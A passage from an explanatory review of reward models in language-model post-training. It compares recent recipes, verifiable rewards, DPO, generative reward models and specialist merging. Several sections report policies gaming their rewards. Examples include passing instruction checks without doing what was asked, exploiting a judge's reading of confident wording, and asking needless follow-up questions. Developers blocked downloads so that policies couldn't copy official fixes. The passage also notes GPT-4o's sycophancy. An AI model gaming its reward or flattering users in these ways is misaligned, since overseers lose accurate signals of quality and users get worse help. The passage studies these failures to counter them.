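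This result is calculated, not measured. Taken literally, the formula would make both the peak distance and the peak score proportional to $k$, so ten rounds of labels would give ten times the improvement. Gao and colleagues say that it must fail beyond some number of rounds. Ziegler and colleagues' summaries provide direct evidence that fresh labels help, as does the work of Asghari and colleagues, who needed only a tenth as many labels when they collected them during training.

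#### Training on discovered mistakes

A trainer can search for a reward model's errors rather than wait for them to emerge during policy training. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model, token by token, towards responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. The trainer then adds these responses to the reward model's training data. REFORM also identifies the labelled pairs that most influence the reward model.

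The approach is attractive because random sampling seldom finds rare errors. In the selection example, correcting the scores of the rare, overrated responses would raise the true quality of the best of 1,000 from −0.42 to 2.29. If the search found only half of those responses, quality would still fall, but only after more optimisation. The best of 1,000 would have a true quality of about 0.6, while the best of 10,000 would nearly always be one of the remaining overrated responses, with a quality close to −2.

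Such a search also needs a reliable way to tell which of the outputs it finds the reward model has scored wrongly. If another model is used for this, the repaired reward model may inherit that model's errors. Users' ratings of GPT-4o favoured agreeable answers, so a search that relied on the same ratings would have found nothing to correct.

### A test with people as the judges

Most measurements of over-optimisation use a gold reward model or GPT-4 as the judge, so they miss any error that the judge shares with the reward model. A decisive test would use human judges who hadn't supplied any of the training labels. It would start from one policy and one set of human labels, and compare an ordinary reward model, an ensemble, a reward model retrained on discovered mistakes, and one that receives fresh human labels, spending the same amount on additional labelling for each. The judges would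 then rate the policies trained with each reward model at increasing KL divergences from the starting policy.

Both the height and the position of each peak would matter. A method that only delays the fall removes the need to stop training at the right moment, while one that raises the peak produces a better policy. If retraining on discovered mistakes raised the peak as much as fresh labels did, developers could replace much of their repeated labelling with an automatic search for mistakes. If fresh labels did clearly better, the remaining errors would be ones that only people can identify.

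The test would need about 1,600 comparisons per policy to detect a 5-point fall in win rate with 80% probability. Measuring four methods at eight distances would take about 50,000 comparisons, the same number Hugging Face gave as the usual amount for training a reward model.

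## Which methods published training recipes use

In the 2022 InstructGPT recipe, a reward model scored every response the policy wrote during reinforcement learning. Most recipes published since late 2025 use automatic checkers wherever a task has a checkable answer. Several still use a reward model for open-ended requests, usually a generative one, and developers train it on far fewer human labels.

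### From three stages to many

In the November lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) divides the history of these recipes into four periods. Recipes in 2022 and 2023 followed InstructGPT's three-stage sequence. In 2024, Llama 3 and Tülu 3 built on that sequence and added stages. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, also became a stage that year. In each round of a multi-round recipe, the model writes new responses, a reward model or judge scores them, and the developer trains on the results with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling (fine-tuning on only the best responses).

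DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the recipe in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and used it to seed reasoning behaviour in the full model, R1. R1 went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, more fine-tuning on selected responses, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth period began in 2026, when developers started to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

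Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their computing power. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%. Some of that computation goes to language models that grade responses. Developers now use these graders heavily for tasks without a checkable answer.

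### Seven recipes compared

The table compares InstructGPT with six later recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) is from Xiaomi, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from DeepSeek and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from NVIDIA. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe that collects no new human labels. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open model from the company Reflection.

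| Recipe | What preference labels train | What scores checkable tasks | What scores open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | A scalar reward model | The reward model | The reward model |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | The policy, through DPO | Programs | A judge |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | None described | Programs and a judge | A judge with written criteria |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | A generative reward model | Rules and tests | The policy itself, acting as the reward model |
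| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | A generative reward model | Programs, with judges for some tasks | The reward model |
| *Rufus-Air* | Nothing new | Programs | A public scalar reward model |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A generative reward model and a judge for evaluations | Programs and judges | The reward model |

Stage names can mislead. *Rufus-Air* uses "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, though nobody labelled any data for the project. NVIDIA and the Allen Institute both include chat in their training with "verifiable" rewards, and the Allen Institute uses a judge to grade it.

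### Tasks with checkable answers

The reinforcement-learning stage in *Olmo 3* used about 105,000 prompts, of which about 80% were mathematics, coding or instruction-following tasks. These tasks did not need a reward model to estimate whether a response was correct, because a program compared the answer with a reference, ran tests on the code, or checked that the response met every constraint in the prompt.

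Training on checked answers is now common. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards (a rubric is a list of written criteria for a judge to apply) "now a standard stage of post-training". In that study, training on a single set of software tasks raised an NVIDIA model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Experts still had to build the tasks, but they did not have to compare responses.

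Neither of these projects used a KL penalty, and the Olmo team saw no over-optimisation without it. The penalty matters less when a program computes the reward, because the program's test stays valid however far the policy moves from the starting model.

Policies can still exploit a checker that tests too little. When only a program checked Beam's instruction-following tasks, the policy learned to satisfy the constraint without doing what the user asked. Reflection then rewarded a response only if a judge also found that it addressed the request. For software tasks, NVIDIA deleted later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked downloads so that the policy couldn't copy the official fix.

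Reflection had a similar problem with factual questions. It first rewarded confident correct answers more than hedged ones, but the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The final version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If a policy is right with probability $p$, its expected reward for answering is $p$, which is higher than the reward for declining only when $p$ is above 0.5.

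### Preference pairs without human labels

Published recipes still use DPO as an intermediate stage, but the preference pairs seldom come from people. For Tülu 3, a judge model compared responses from a varied pool of models. The Olmo team couldn't do this for its reasoning model because few open models published their reasoning. For each of 200,000 prompts, it instead used a response from Qwen 3 32B as the chosen one and a response from Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected one. No person or judge model compared the two responses, so the label means only that the chosen one came from a stronger model.

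The contrast between chosen and rejected responses was more useful than the chosen responses alone. DPO on the pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9. Further supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5, because the model had already learned from better examples.

*Olmo 3* also tests the stages in different combinations, with one training run for each:

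| Stages | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 |
| With DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO and reinforcement learning therefore each added something the other didn't. The benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, so the result is only weak evidence about human preferences. It also doesn't show whether a reward model helps, because none of the versions used one.

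NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also uses DPO before reinforcement learning. It combines DPO with a second loss computed on single responses, and labels responses by whether they reached the correct answer. None of the recipes in the table relies on stored pairs alone.

### Open-ended requests

For open-ended requests, many developers now give a judge a rubric, have it assess each criterion and combine the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes training depend heavily on the judge's quality. Xiaomi gives its judge reference answers as well as a rubric. The Olmo team simply has Qwen 3 32B score each response between 0 and 1.

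#### Reward models as large as the policy

DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy network also acts as a generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge responses as well as write them. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small, varied set of human labels, because the model can use its own reasoning to generalize from them to other tasks.

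Ziegler and colleagues tried sharing one network between the policy and the reward model in 2019 and gave it up because it overfitted their labels. DeepSeek starts from a far more capable model, which may be why sharing now works. But in describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't compare it with a separate reward model, and a policy that scores its own outputs may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

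NVIDIA has kept RLHF for chat. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses it as a separate stage after reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained a chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF. NVIDIA found that larger and more capable policies were more likely to exploit the reward model, particularly a smaller or weaker one. Generative reward models that reason before they judge reduced the problem but left many failures, so NVIDIA built a new reward model from Ultra.

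InstructGPT had instead used a reward model much smaller than the policy. Gao and colleagues, who tested policies of up to 6 billion parameters, found that a larger policy exploited the reward model no faster than a smaller one. NVIDIA's experience also suggests that this finding may not hold for policies above that size.

NVIDIA's reward model can judge responses by written principles, so trainers can change what they reward between rounds without retraining the reward model. Before any reinforcement learning, NVIDIA also uses a generative reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses for supervised fine-tuning on chat.

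Scalar reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* uses an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 collection to score the policy's responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and discards the dataset's human labels. Responses to the more varied prompts in another dataset, HelpSteer3, were hard for the reward model to score reliably. Training on these prompts raised the reward slowly and made the policy worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

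#### Human labels as a check on the reward model

Reflection gives the most detailed recent account of how human labels and a reward model are used together. Every two weeks, it collects labels on responses from the newest versions of its model, Beam, and from other companies' models. Each batch covers only 200 to 300 prompts, compared with InstructGPT's 33,000, and five people label each pair of responses.

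Reflection uses human preference labels to calibrate both a judge for evaluations and the generative reward model for training. To calibrate the judge, it tried many versions of the instructions and looked for the one that made the judge's choices agree most closely with people's. This makes the distinction between a judge and a reward model less clear, since preference labels can shape a model's instructions without changing its weights.

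In early batches, people's overall preference depended most on how thoroughly a response covered the request. As Beam improved, thoroughness mattered less and staying focused mattered more. A reward model fitted only to the early labels would have kept pushing an already thorough model to cover more.

During training, the reward model compares each of Beam's responses with a fixed response from another model and picks one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better. Reflection also tried scoring responses individually, but the scores were too close together. Using the reward model's probabilities gave nearly the maximum reward for slight differences, a problem Wang and colleagues also found.

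In Reflection's first version of the recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second version, quality levelled off early. It improved steadily only after Reflection used stronger judges and better comparison responses and fixed the exploits. One fix penalised unnecessary follow-up questions, which the policy had learned to ask from tasks where follow-up questions were required. The evaluation judge predicted that the finished model would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

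### Merging specialist models

Training one model on every task at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* introduced a remedy called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi trains separate specialists, or teachers, in areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, each with its own source of reward. A single student model then writes responses, and the teacher for that kind of task supplies a signal for each token:

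$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the signal is −1.10 and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a checker usually gives one result for the whole response.

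Distilling several specialist teachers into one student model spread quickly in 2026. DeepSeek and NVIDIA each merged more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve, *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes merging two. Microsoft also distilled specialists into one student for MAI-Thinking-1, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *microsoft strikes out on its own*.

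By default, Xiaomi adds ordinary rewards to the teachers' signal, but the Solar, Motif and Beam recipes leave them out. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* argues that a teacher's probabilities already reflect the reward that trained it. This fits the theory, since if a teacher were the best policy for its reward, a student that copied it would be too. Real teachers only approximate the best policy, and the student can inherit any errors they learned from a reward model.

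Xiaomi's results show that merging works better for some skills than for others. In the last two rows of the table, no specialist outperformed the student.

| Benchmark | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
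| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Merging also works less well for responses unlike those the teacher learned from, because the teacher's probabilities are less informative there. On GDPval, a test of office work, NVIDIA's student scored 28.9 before merging and its teacher scored 49.5. Merging alone raised the student's score to 35.3, but it reached 46.7 when NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned the student on data like the teacher's before merging.

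### What developers don't publish

Nearly all these details come from developers that release their models for others to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models, don't publish comparable recipes. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that merge specialist models, but gives no details. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI disclosed that it combined several reward signals in 2025, including users' ratings, but didn't explain how it produced the others.

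Outsiders therefore can't tell how many human labels these companies collect or whether they still fit scalar reward models to those labels. Their practice may well differ from the published recipes, because they have more users and more money for labelling, and so less need to replace human preferences with an AI judge. Even a company that describes its use of human preferences may leave the training method unclear. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, for example, presents preference data as a way to check whether higher benchmark scores make the model better for users.

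The open reports have gaps too. DeepSeek, for example, calls its set of human labels minimal but doesn't give its size. Developers explain their choices more often than they test them against alternatives, so a method's popularity is only weak evidence that it works best.

### Whether reward models are still standard

Reward models are still standard for open-ended tasks, if the term includes generative reward models. Four of the six recent recipes in the table use a reward model to score the policy's new responses, and the other two use a judge. Direct training on stored preference pairs has not replaced this scoring.

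The six recent recipes no longer follow InstructGPT, which scored every response with one scalar reward model fitted to a large set of human comparisons. Programs now score most mathematics and coding tasks, and only *Rufus-Air* still uses a scalar reward model for the rest. All six use reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, with a source of reward that depends on the task.
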